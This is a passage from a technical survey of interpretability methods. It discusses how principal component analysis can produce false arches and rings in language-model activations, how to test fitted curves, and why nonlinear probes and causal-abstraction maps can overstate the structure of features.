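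The order along the arch is correct in this model. The first coordinate alone is slightly less reliable because sin(3.67u) peaks at u = 0.43 and then falls, so sorting by that coordinate would misplace roughly the outermost 7% of members at each end.

In the real data, the order along the curve mostly agreed with a rating based on 20 votes chosen by a liberal advocacy group, but it separated some Republicans with the same rating. Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht each took the liberal position on three of the 20 votes, but never on the same one. They ranked 248th and 373rd. Position along the curve therefore measured similarity of voting records, which is related to ideology but isn't the same thing. Naming a position along a curve of activations after a concept requires the same caution.

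### Why smooth similarity produces waves

The mathematics is simplest for a loop. Suppose a concept has K values arranged in a circle, and the similarity between the average activations for values i and j is c(i − j), which depends only on how many steps apart they are. Multiplying the table of similarities by a wave with m cycles gives

Σⱼ c(i − j) cos(2πmj/K) = ĉ(m) · cos(2πmi/K),

where ĉ(m) = Σₕ c(h) cos(2πmh/K). The result is the same wave multiplied by a number, so the wave is an eigenvector of the table. The corresponding sine wave has the same eigenvalue. If similarity falls off gradually with distance, ĉ(m) is generally largest for the slowest waves. After centering, the first two principal components are then a cosine and a sine with one cycle each, and plotting them gives a circle.

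The same effect appears in physics. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, connects Fourier waves to the principal components of systems on a regular grid whose statistics are the same everywhere. In neuroscience, Shinn named the effect "phantom oscillations" because smooth recordings can have oscillating principal components even when nothing in the recordings oscillates. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, cite Shinn's result to warn that a simple and intuitive picture from dimensionality reduction can mislead.

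If the values lie along a line instead of a loop, the first two principal components are roughly half a cycle and a full cycle of a cosine, and plotting them against each other gives an arch. Random drift alone can produce this arch. Suppose each year's average activation is the previous year's plus a random step of fixed length, perpendicular to all earlier steps. If x is the fraction of the century that has passed, the components are close to cos(πx), cos(2πx), cos(3πx) and so on, and the first three account for about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. Since cos(2πx) = 2cos²(πx) − 1, the first two form approximately a parabola. A principal curve fitted in this plane would put the years in the right order and follow the arch closely, but the bend would come from the drift.

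We can distinguish random drift from a smooth curve by comparing distances over short gaps. Along a smooth curve, doubling a small gap in years roughly doubles the distance between the averages. Under random drift, doubling the gap multiplies the distance by only √2 (about 1.41). Splitting each group in half, as described earlier, can remove the noise in the measured distances.

Random walks may also appear across layers, since each layer of a language model adds an update to the activation. *The purposeful drunkard*, an online forum post, notes that a random walk from layer to layer means that one has found no pattern in the processing. A comment on the post adds that one can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing everything about an arch because its shape is familiar. In a process that develops in stages, the turning point of the second component tends to line up with the midpoint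 of development, even if that is far from the midpoint in time.

### A ring planted in text

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) shows how the order of a text can create a ring in activations. Jerpelea had Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents. At each token, a program pushed the model's activations along one of eight sparse autoencoder directions, chosen to be unrelated to each other. The direction stayed the same for about 20 tokens on average, then switched to one of its two neighbors on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small model from scratch on the text and averaged its activations over the tokens written under each direction.

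In layers 9 to 11, the eight averages formed a ring in the right order. Traces of the previous state could explain this ring by themselves, even if they were small. Suppose the model represented the states by eight perpendicular vectors of equal length, which have no order, and each measured average was 80% its own state's vector and 10% each neighbor's. The first two principal components would still show a perfect ring in the right order, accounting for 41% of the variance.

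When Jerpelea used only the text before each document's first switch, the ring disappeared from the first two components. To look for it elsewhere, Jerpelea fitted the averages μᵢ with

μᵢ ≈ u cos(2πi/8) + v sin(2πi/8),

where u and v can be any two vectors. At layer 11, this explained 38% of the variance among the averages. Jerpelea repeated the fit for all 2,520 ways of arranging eight states around a ring, and the true order came first.

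The effect is small but hard to attribute to chance. Averaged over all possible orders, the fit explains exactly 2/7 (about 29%) of the variance, whatever the eight averages are. The true order adds about nine percentage points. If the order had no effect, the true order would rank first once in 2,520 times. Even if layer 11 were chosen as the best of the model's 12 layers, the probability of this happening by chance would be at most 0.5%.

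The best control is a second model, which Jerpelea trained on text with the same eight directions and switching rate, but with switches to any of the other seven states. In that model, the true order ranked near the middle, so the ring probably came from the order of the switches and not from the directions themselves. The study has no causal test of whether the model uses the ring.

A principal curve fitted to these averages over all the text could have found a ring that memory alone can explain. If fitted using only the text before the first switch, it might have missed the genuine ring, which accounts for too little of the variance there to guide the algorithm.

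### Curves from features that occur together

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* found curves in the strengths of separate features that tend to occur together. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg fed the 366 dates of a leap year, without the year, to an embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector. They picked out 12 month-related features from the 131,072 in a sparse autoencoder. Principal component analysis of the strengths of those 12 features produced a curve.

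The wave calculation suggests how this could happen. Suppose each month's feature is fully active on its own dates and a fifth as active in the two neighboring months. The first two components then place the months in a perfect circle, even though these components account for only about a third of the variance. The 12 features could point in any 12 directions, so the circle doesn't require a dedicated two-dimensional representation of the date. The Ising model from Bhalla and colleagues would probably still group these features, because neighboring months depend on each other directly.

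The color example in the same paper involved more selection. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg started with 765 colors and kept 374 that were fairly saturated and bright but not too pale. They also chose eight features that seemed to be about color. They say they made both choices by exploring the data. Removing grays and pale colors takes out the middle of the color wheel, so the remaining colors are more likely to look like a ring. This is reasonable for their purpose of showing that separate features can reproduce a curved pattern. In a test of whether a network represents color as a loop, however, the filter would be partly responsible for any loop found.

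### Testing a fitted curve

A useful first test is to run the same procedure on data with the same covariance as the activations but no curve. After reducing the activations to a few principal components, one can draw an artificial data set in which the components are independent Gaussians with the observed variances. If Hastie's conjecture about ellipsoidal clouds is right, any bend in the fit comes from the finite sample or the procedure. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how much variance a false curve typically explains. The artificial runs must use the same spans, starting curves and choice between open and closed fits as the real one. In a plane where both directions have equal variance, a closed circle explains 79% of the variance of a Gaussian cloud, so an explained variance of 80% would be very little evidence of a real curve.

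Real activations could differ from a Gaussian cloud for many reasons other than a curve, such as a concept that appears in only a few texts and gives some components extreme values. A stricter comparison is to shuffle the values of each component separately across the texts, which preserves each component's distribution but destroys any relationship between components. If a curve fits the real activations better than it fits either the Gaussian or the shuffled data, that is evidence that the components depend on each other, though separate clumps could produce the same result.

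For averages in a known order, the real curve has to be compared with random averages that are equally smooth, meaning that their similarity falls off with the gap between values in the same way as in the real data. These random averages will usually form arches or loops too. If the real curve looks like a typical draw, its bend is not evidence of anything beyond smooth similarity.

Shuffling the labels tests whether a flexible method could match any labels equally well. For each shuffle, the researcher has to repeat every step that used the labels, including the choice of subspace and layer. Shuffling does not detect confounding. In the calculation with eight perpendicular vectors, the true order would fit better than every shuffled order even though memory alone produced the ring. Only a change in the data, such as Jerpelea's restriction to the text before the first switch, reveals the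 confound.

The bootstrap measures how much a curve would vary between samples. Hastie used it on data from a company that bought computer chip waste for its gold. Two laboratories had each measured the gold content of 250 samples, and the principal curve had a kink where the company's own laboratory gave lower values than the outside one. To test whether the kink was real, Hastie drew 25 new data sets of 250 points from the original, with replacement, and fitted a curve to each. In the range of the kink, none of the 25 curves crossed the line where the two laboratories' measurements are equal.

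With no crossings in 25 attempts, the true crossing rate could be as high as 11% at 95% confidence, so a few hundred curves would be better. Hastie also started every fit from the original curve, which saves time but hides any dependence on the starting line, so some runs on activations should start elsewhere. The bootstrap can't detect bias either, because all the curves share it.

Tokens from the same document are related, so it is better to resample activations by whole documents. Resampling also biases cross-validation toward small spans, because about 63% of the points in a bootstrap sample have at least one exact copy in it, and a point can be left out while its copy is kept. Choosing the span before resampling avoids this.

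Held-out data are most useful for checking the order of activations along a curve. One can fit separate curves to two halves of the data, project a third set of activations onto both, and compare the two orders, allowing for reversal. One can also check whether the new activations that project to each stretch of a curve average to a point on that stretch. Both checks can expose overfitting, but neither would detect a phantom arch, because similarity between activations varies just as smoothly in new data from the same source. New prompts with a different structure are a harder test.

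These tests all check for false curves, but a method may also find nothing because it is not sensitive enough. To measure its sensitivity, one can add a known circle to real activations by choosing two random perpendicular unit vectors u and v, giving each text a random angle θ, and adding r(cos θ · u + sin θ · v) to its activation. One then reduces the radius r until the method no longer recovers the order of the angles. If this happens while the circle is still larger than known features in the same model, failing to find a curve is weak evidence that none exists.

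*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) uses a fully artificial version of this idea to test dictionaries made of small blocks of directions. Its "Manifold Zoo" places 128 features in 128 dimensions. Half are straight lines, and the rest are circles, helices and other curved shapes. In one version of the data, the features activate independently, and in another, some tend to occur together. The same data would be a good test of principal curves. The straight features would show how often the method reports a bend that isn't there, and comparing the two versions would show whether correlation makes such errors more common.

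## Whether nonlinear probes overstate structure

Even if a nonlinear probe predicts the year from activations much better than a linear one, the years may not lie on a curve, because a probe's accuracy doesn't measure a feature's shape. Nonlinear probes can also succeed by performing computations that the network never performed.

### Decoders and curve fits

The word "probe" can refer to a decoder, which predicts a label from an activation, or to a curve fit, which works in the opposite direction and maps a label, or a position along a curve, to a point in activation space. Modell's Manifold Probe contains both, since its first stage decodes functions of the date and its second stage maps a date to a point.

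With squared error and unlimited data, each method estimates a different average:

- An unrestricted decoder estimates E[z | x], the average label for an activation.
- A curve fitted with labels estimates E[x | z], the average activation for a label.
- A principal curve estimates E[x | λ_f(x) = λ], the average activation for a position that the algorithm worked out from the activations themselves.

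Model bias comes from averaging activations over points that noise has moved along the curve, and it pushes bends outwards. Estimation bias comes from averaging activations over too long a stretch of the curve, and it pulls bends inwards. A decoder averages labels instead of activations and doesn't return a curve, so it can't have either bias.

Decoders have two typical faults of their own. A probe with excess capacity can learn the task by itself, and predictions tend to fall too close to the mean. For the best predictor of z, linear or not, the covariance between prediction and label equals the variance of the predictions, so a straight line fitted to the predictions as a function of the true label has slope R². The Manifold Probe's predictions shrink in the same way.

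### A straight line that rewards a nonlinear probe

A constructed example, which does not come from the literature, separates accuracy from shape. A concept z is uniform between 0 and 1, and a network stores it without noise at position z³ along a straight line. This manifold has no curvature. The best linear probe for z has

R² = Cov(z, z³)² / (Var(z) · Var(z³)) = (3/40)² / (1/12 · 9/112) = 0.84.

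When activations lie on a straight line at position z³, a nonlinear probe that learns the cube root has an R² of 1. A linear probe predicts 0.27 for z = 0, 0.38 for z = 0.5 and 1.2 for z = 1. Its errors come from uneven spacing, because the lower half of the concept's range takes up only an eighth of the line. A quadratic probe would reach an R² of 0.94 and a cubic one 0.97, so even a slightly more flexible probe would show a gain that could be mistaken for evidence of a bend. If we used z³ as the label instead of z, the linear probe would be perfect, even though the activations would be the same.

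Noise can give a nonlinear probe a slight advantage over a linear one even when the spacing is uniform. If z lies between 0 and 1 and the noise is Gaussian, the best prediction levels off near 0 and 1 because no label lies outside that range, and a linear probe cannot fit this levelling off.

The converse case is a circle, with activations (cos z, sin z) for an angle z. Linear probes for cos z and sin z both have an R² of 1, so a nonlinear probe gains nothing, even though the circle curves everywhere. A linear probe for the angle itself, measured from −π to π, has an R² of 6/π², or about 0.61. A nonlinear probe can therefore gain 0 or 0.39 in R² on the same circle, depending on how we write the label.

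The nonlinearity a probe needs can grow without limit while the circle stays the same. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tested polynomial probes on a circle with alternating labels. A polynomial of degree d can change sign at most 2d times around a circle, so 2N alternating labels need degree N. For every N from 2 to 8, probes of degree N − 1 stayed at chance, while probes of degree N scored between 0.985 and 0.995 on new points.

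Real activations show the same dependence on the label. Modell also applied the Manifold Probe to 17,381 places in the mainland United States, again in Llama 2-7b. The best-predicted function of location had a higher R² than latitude or longitude. After a rotation to make them easier to interpret, many of the leading functions distinguished individual states. Linear probes for latitude and longitude had therefore understated how much about location was linearly readable.

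The number of independent functions that linear readouts can predict is a better guide to shape than the gain from a nonlinear probe. A straight line has only one such function, however unevenly the points are spaced. In the z³ example, the Manifold Probe would find only a rescaled z³, and its fitted curve would be the correct straight line. On the circle, it would find two functions. Noise can still lower the count by hiding functions that vary only slightly along the curve, and other features that depend on z can raise it by adding false ones.

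### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a measure of how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its activation in the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech, used everywhere the word appeared. The network cannot have learned these random labels, so a probe can only succeed by recognizing the word and memorizing its label. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

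The table gives results in percent for a linear probe and for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small neural networks, with one hidden layer.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained 0.1 percentage points over the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so its slight advantage on the real task is poor evidence of nonlinear structure. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain such probes, didn't help. The linear probe also memorized most of the random labels.

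The MLP probe's errors suggest how it can find a distinction that the network doesn't make. The probe often labeled singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate signs of plurality and of being a proper noun, which the linear probe was less able to do.

Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because the word is easier to recognize there.

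A researcher could apply a similar control to the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku by assigning a random number to each count from 1 to 150. Within the curve's six-dimensional subspace, a linear fit to the 150 average activations would explain about 6/149, or 4%, of the variance in the random numbers. An MLP could explain much more by fitting each stretch of the curve separately. In the full activation space, though, even a linear fit could match all 150 random numbers exactly, so a linear probe guards against overstating structure only when the dimension is low or the data are plentiful.

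*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives a word such as "love" a single label, although the word can be a noun or a verb in real text. The best model for the control task therefore only memorizes labels, which makes the task an odd counterpart to the real one. The paper proposes control functions as a different baseline. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A complicated probe, or one that needs many examples, requires more bits, so researchers don't need to tune the probe for selectivity.

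*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity gave the wrong ranking. Its probe prompts the language model to name the part of speech. The probe got 74.48% on the control task, so selectivity would rank it the worst of the probes compared, while the paper's other tests ranked it the best. The paper attributes this to the control task's assumption that only the probe can learn random labels, which can fail.

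Researchers still use control tasks, often with labels designed around a particular confound. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an activation from a written chain of reasoning helps a model answer directly. Activations from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes outperformed this control, by an average of 0.263 AUROC in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

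Probes trained on simpler inputs are another useful baseline. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) probed CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, for the spatial relation a caption describes. In an early layer, an MLP probe raised the score to 0.214, but the same MLP scored 0.218 when given only the caption's words without their order. The apparent nonlinear structure may therefore be only what an MLP can infer from the words. A linear probe on the word list scored higher than both, at 0.359, so a more flexible probe does not always score higher.

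### The nonlinear representation dilemma

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that changing activations and watching the output is not enough to avoid these problems if the method may use any nonlinear map.

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher learns an invertible map from activations to new coordinates and assigns some of those coordinates to a variable in the algorithm. To test the assignment, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, replaces the chosen coordinates for one input with those from the other, and maps the result back to an activation. The network's output should then change as the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps that produce the predicted output.

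Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm under five conditions:

- There are at most countably many inputs, as with text.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- Some activation at every layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

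Intuitively, an activation that identifies its input contains all the information about that input. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore sort these activations by any variable and send each altered activation to a point in activation space that produces the required output.

In practice, such maps were learnable even for networks that cannot do the task. In one experiment, the network had to judge whether two pairs of vectors had the same relation, meaning that the vectors matched within both pairs or within neither. Linear maps worked less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, but nonlinear maps removed the difference. In an untrained network, the most flexible map still reached more than 80%.

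In another experiment, Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters completed sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The algorithm's only internal variable was the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached near-perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the largest map worked almost perfectly from the start. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance more closely.

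The maps had low test accuracy when the training and test sentences used different names. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a map can be learned from limited data. In the equality task, no map did much better than 50% for an algorithm whose variable was a copy of the first vector, probably because even the nonlinear map was too small.

These results concern maps used for interventions, but decoders have the same weakness. Hewitt and Liang had already noted that if activations preserve all the information in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task. Nonlinear maps can also change the shape of a feature manifold. For example, the map (s, t) → (s, t + s²) is invertible and turns a horizontal line into a parabola. A successful intervention in the new coordinates therefore doesn't reveal the feature's shape in the original ones.

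### Predicting activations from features

A decoder's score is also a poor measure of how much of the activation a feature accounts for. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) instead use an encoding probe, which predicts activations from a list of features by linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They then drop one group of features, refit, and measure how much the unexplained share of the variance rises. The rise measures what the dropped group adds beyond the remaining features.

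They applied the method to about 230,000 short frames of audio in versions of the speech model wav2vec2. Decoders for the basic version identified the speaker with up to 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with up to 70.3%. We can't tell from these accuracies which feature matters more, because the tasks differ in difficulty. In the encoding probe, phonetic features contributed more than speaker identity at every layer, which is the opposite ranking.

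The contrast was sharpest in a version trained to identify speakers. Decoders could still recover speech sounds from its top layers with nontrivial accuracy, but removing the phonetic features barely affected the encoding probe, while removing speaker identity left almost all of the variance unexplained. A decoder can therefore recover a feature that accounts for a negligible part of the activation.

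Encoding probes resemble the label-based curve fits in earlier sections, and their results also depend on how we write the label. In the z³ example, a linear encoding probe given z explains 84% of the variance and recovers the correct line with the wrong spacing. On the circle, the same probe given the angle z explains only 30%, because it can only fit a straight line. Given cos z and sin z, it explains all of the variance.

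The method also favors large groups of features. When Shen and colleagues cut the vector describing each word from 100 numbers to 25, its measured contribution fell to about 57% of the original, and with 10 numbers it fell to about 29%. They therefore advise caution in ranking different features and place more weight on comparing the same feature across models. The method is also purely observational, so the variance a feature explains may not reflect how much the output depends on it.

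### The case that linear probes understate structure

The main argument for nonlinear probes is that linear ones can miss information completely. Lee and Kondor placed two bits, a and b, each either −1 or 1, along separate directions in a 64-dimensional space and tested whether probes could detect when a = b. The answer depends on the product ab, which no linear readout can compute. A linear probe scored 0.501, which is chance, and a quadratic probe scored 1.000. The information was present, but the network in this example stored only the two bits, and the quadratic probe computed the comparison.

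Their test on language models raises the same issue. They trained linear probes for 30 properties of subjects and verbs in three Pythia models, then used the scores from these probes as inputs to further probes that predicted whether a subject and a verb agree in number. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.733 to 0.755, while a probe that multiplies two linear readouts reached 0.901 to 0.955. They took each subject and verb from different sentences to avoid clues from the context, so the model never processed the two words together and couldn't have compared them. The second probe's high AUROC shows that each activation contains information about grammatical number and that the probe itself computed the agreement.

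Lee and Kondor propose a principled way to limit probe capacity. Two models with identical outputs can differ by a linear change of coordinates and a shift in their final layer, so a family of probes should not depend on the choice of coordinates. They prove that, apart from the trivial family, every such family with a finite number of parameters consists of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. A researcher could therefore raise the degree one step at a time instead of going straight to an MLP. This alone won't prevent overfitting. In the agreement test, an unrestricted quadratic probe did worse than the single product because it fitted the training data almost perfectly.

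*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence from ordinary model activations. Three models with two to three billion parameters answered trivia questions. The researchers appended "True" or "False" to each answer and trained probes to predict whether that word was right. Correct and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so a probe could not make this prediction from the answer or the word alone. The best linear probes had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.71, and MLPs had 0.69 to 0.76.

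This label is also a comparison of two bits, whether the answer is correct and which word was appended. If the activation stored the two bits along separate directions and stored nothing else about the comparison, a linear probe would score at chance. The linear probes' scores therefore suggest that the models did part of the comparison themselves. The MLP probe's extra accuracy could come from a nonlinear representation of the result or from the probe finishing the comparison.

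Memorization is unlikely to explain the MLP's advantage, because the MLP beat every linear probe in five of six cases on two question sets not used for training. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B on questions about obscure entities, where the linear probe that used the direction between the two class averages scored 0.67 and the MLP scored 0.57.

A poorly fitted linear probe can also make a nonlinear one look better than it is. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) compared linear methods for detecting false answers. Projecting onto the difference between the class averages gave an AUROC of 0.834. A method that also accounts for correlations between dimensions, with a correction for limited data, reached 0.920, and logistic regression reached 0.952. An MLP compared only with the class-average projection could appear to have found a curve when a better linear direction would have performed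 as well. Bhandari and colleagues found that such corrections made almost no difference in their tests, so a poorly fitted linear probe does not explain their result.

In other studies, nonlinear probes improved only slightly on linear ones. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that MLPs improved the detection of true medical statements by an average of 0.037 AUROC for facts not in the training data. In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), MLPs scored lower than linear probes in 11 of 12 comparisons on a data set of 565 examples. On a data set of 15,384 examples, they scored higher in all 12, by 0.007 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nonlinear probes can therefore miss nonlinear information when the data set is small, but most of the information in both cases was linearly readable.

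### Information, geometry and use

Most of the disagreement comes from conflating three claims: that the information is present in the activations, that the network has computed the label, and that the feature is curved. If a nonlinear decoder succeeds on genuinely new inputs and beats suitable controls, the first claim is true. Linear probes can understate how much information is present, as the two-bit example shows. But researchers are wrong to treat a nonlinear probe's success as evidence for the other two claims.

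A useful first step in studying geometry is to change the label. If a nonlinear probe's gain disappears when the linear probe predicts a suitable function of z, as it does for z³, the gain came from the choice of label. Any remaining gain may come from noise or from the probe combining z with another feature. Curvature has to be measured on points in activation space, with the previous section's checks for false curves.

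Showing that a model uses a feature requires interventions, and the interventional evidence for nonlinear features is thinner. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a pretrained large language model with a nonlinear representation of a causal variable, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have nonlinear representations. The circles that Engels and colleagues found are not exceptions, because each lies in a linear subspace. The steering experiments along splines are evidence that curved paths matter, but those paths also lie within linear subspaces.

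Interventions restricted to linear maps can also overstate structure. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for the carried 1 in two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B. Rotations of the activation space could not isolate it, but a rotation followed by a linear map of two coordinates could. Swapping the resulting feature between inputs changed the answer by 10, as expected. However, the method had joined two separate directions, one along which activations differ between sums with and without a carry, and another that changes the answer. With a similar map, they could make the carry change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible addition algorithm would do.

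Deleting the two-dimensional subspace lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random subspaces left it at about 99.1%. The model therefore seems to add without relying on this feature, even though changing the feature controls the answer. Deletion is a useful complement to steering for curved features as well, but a small effect is not conclusive because other parts of a model can compensate.
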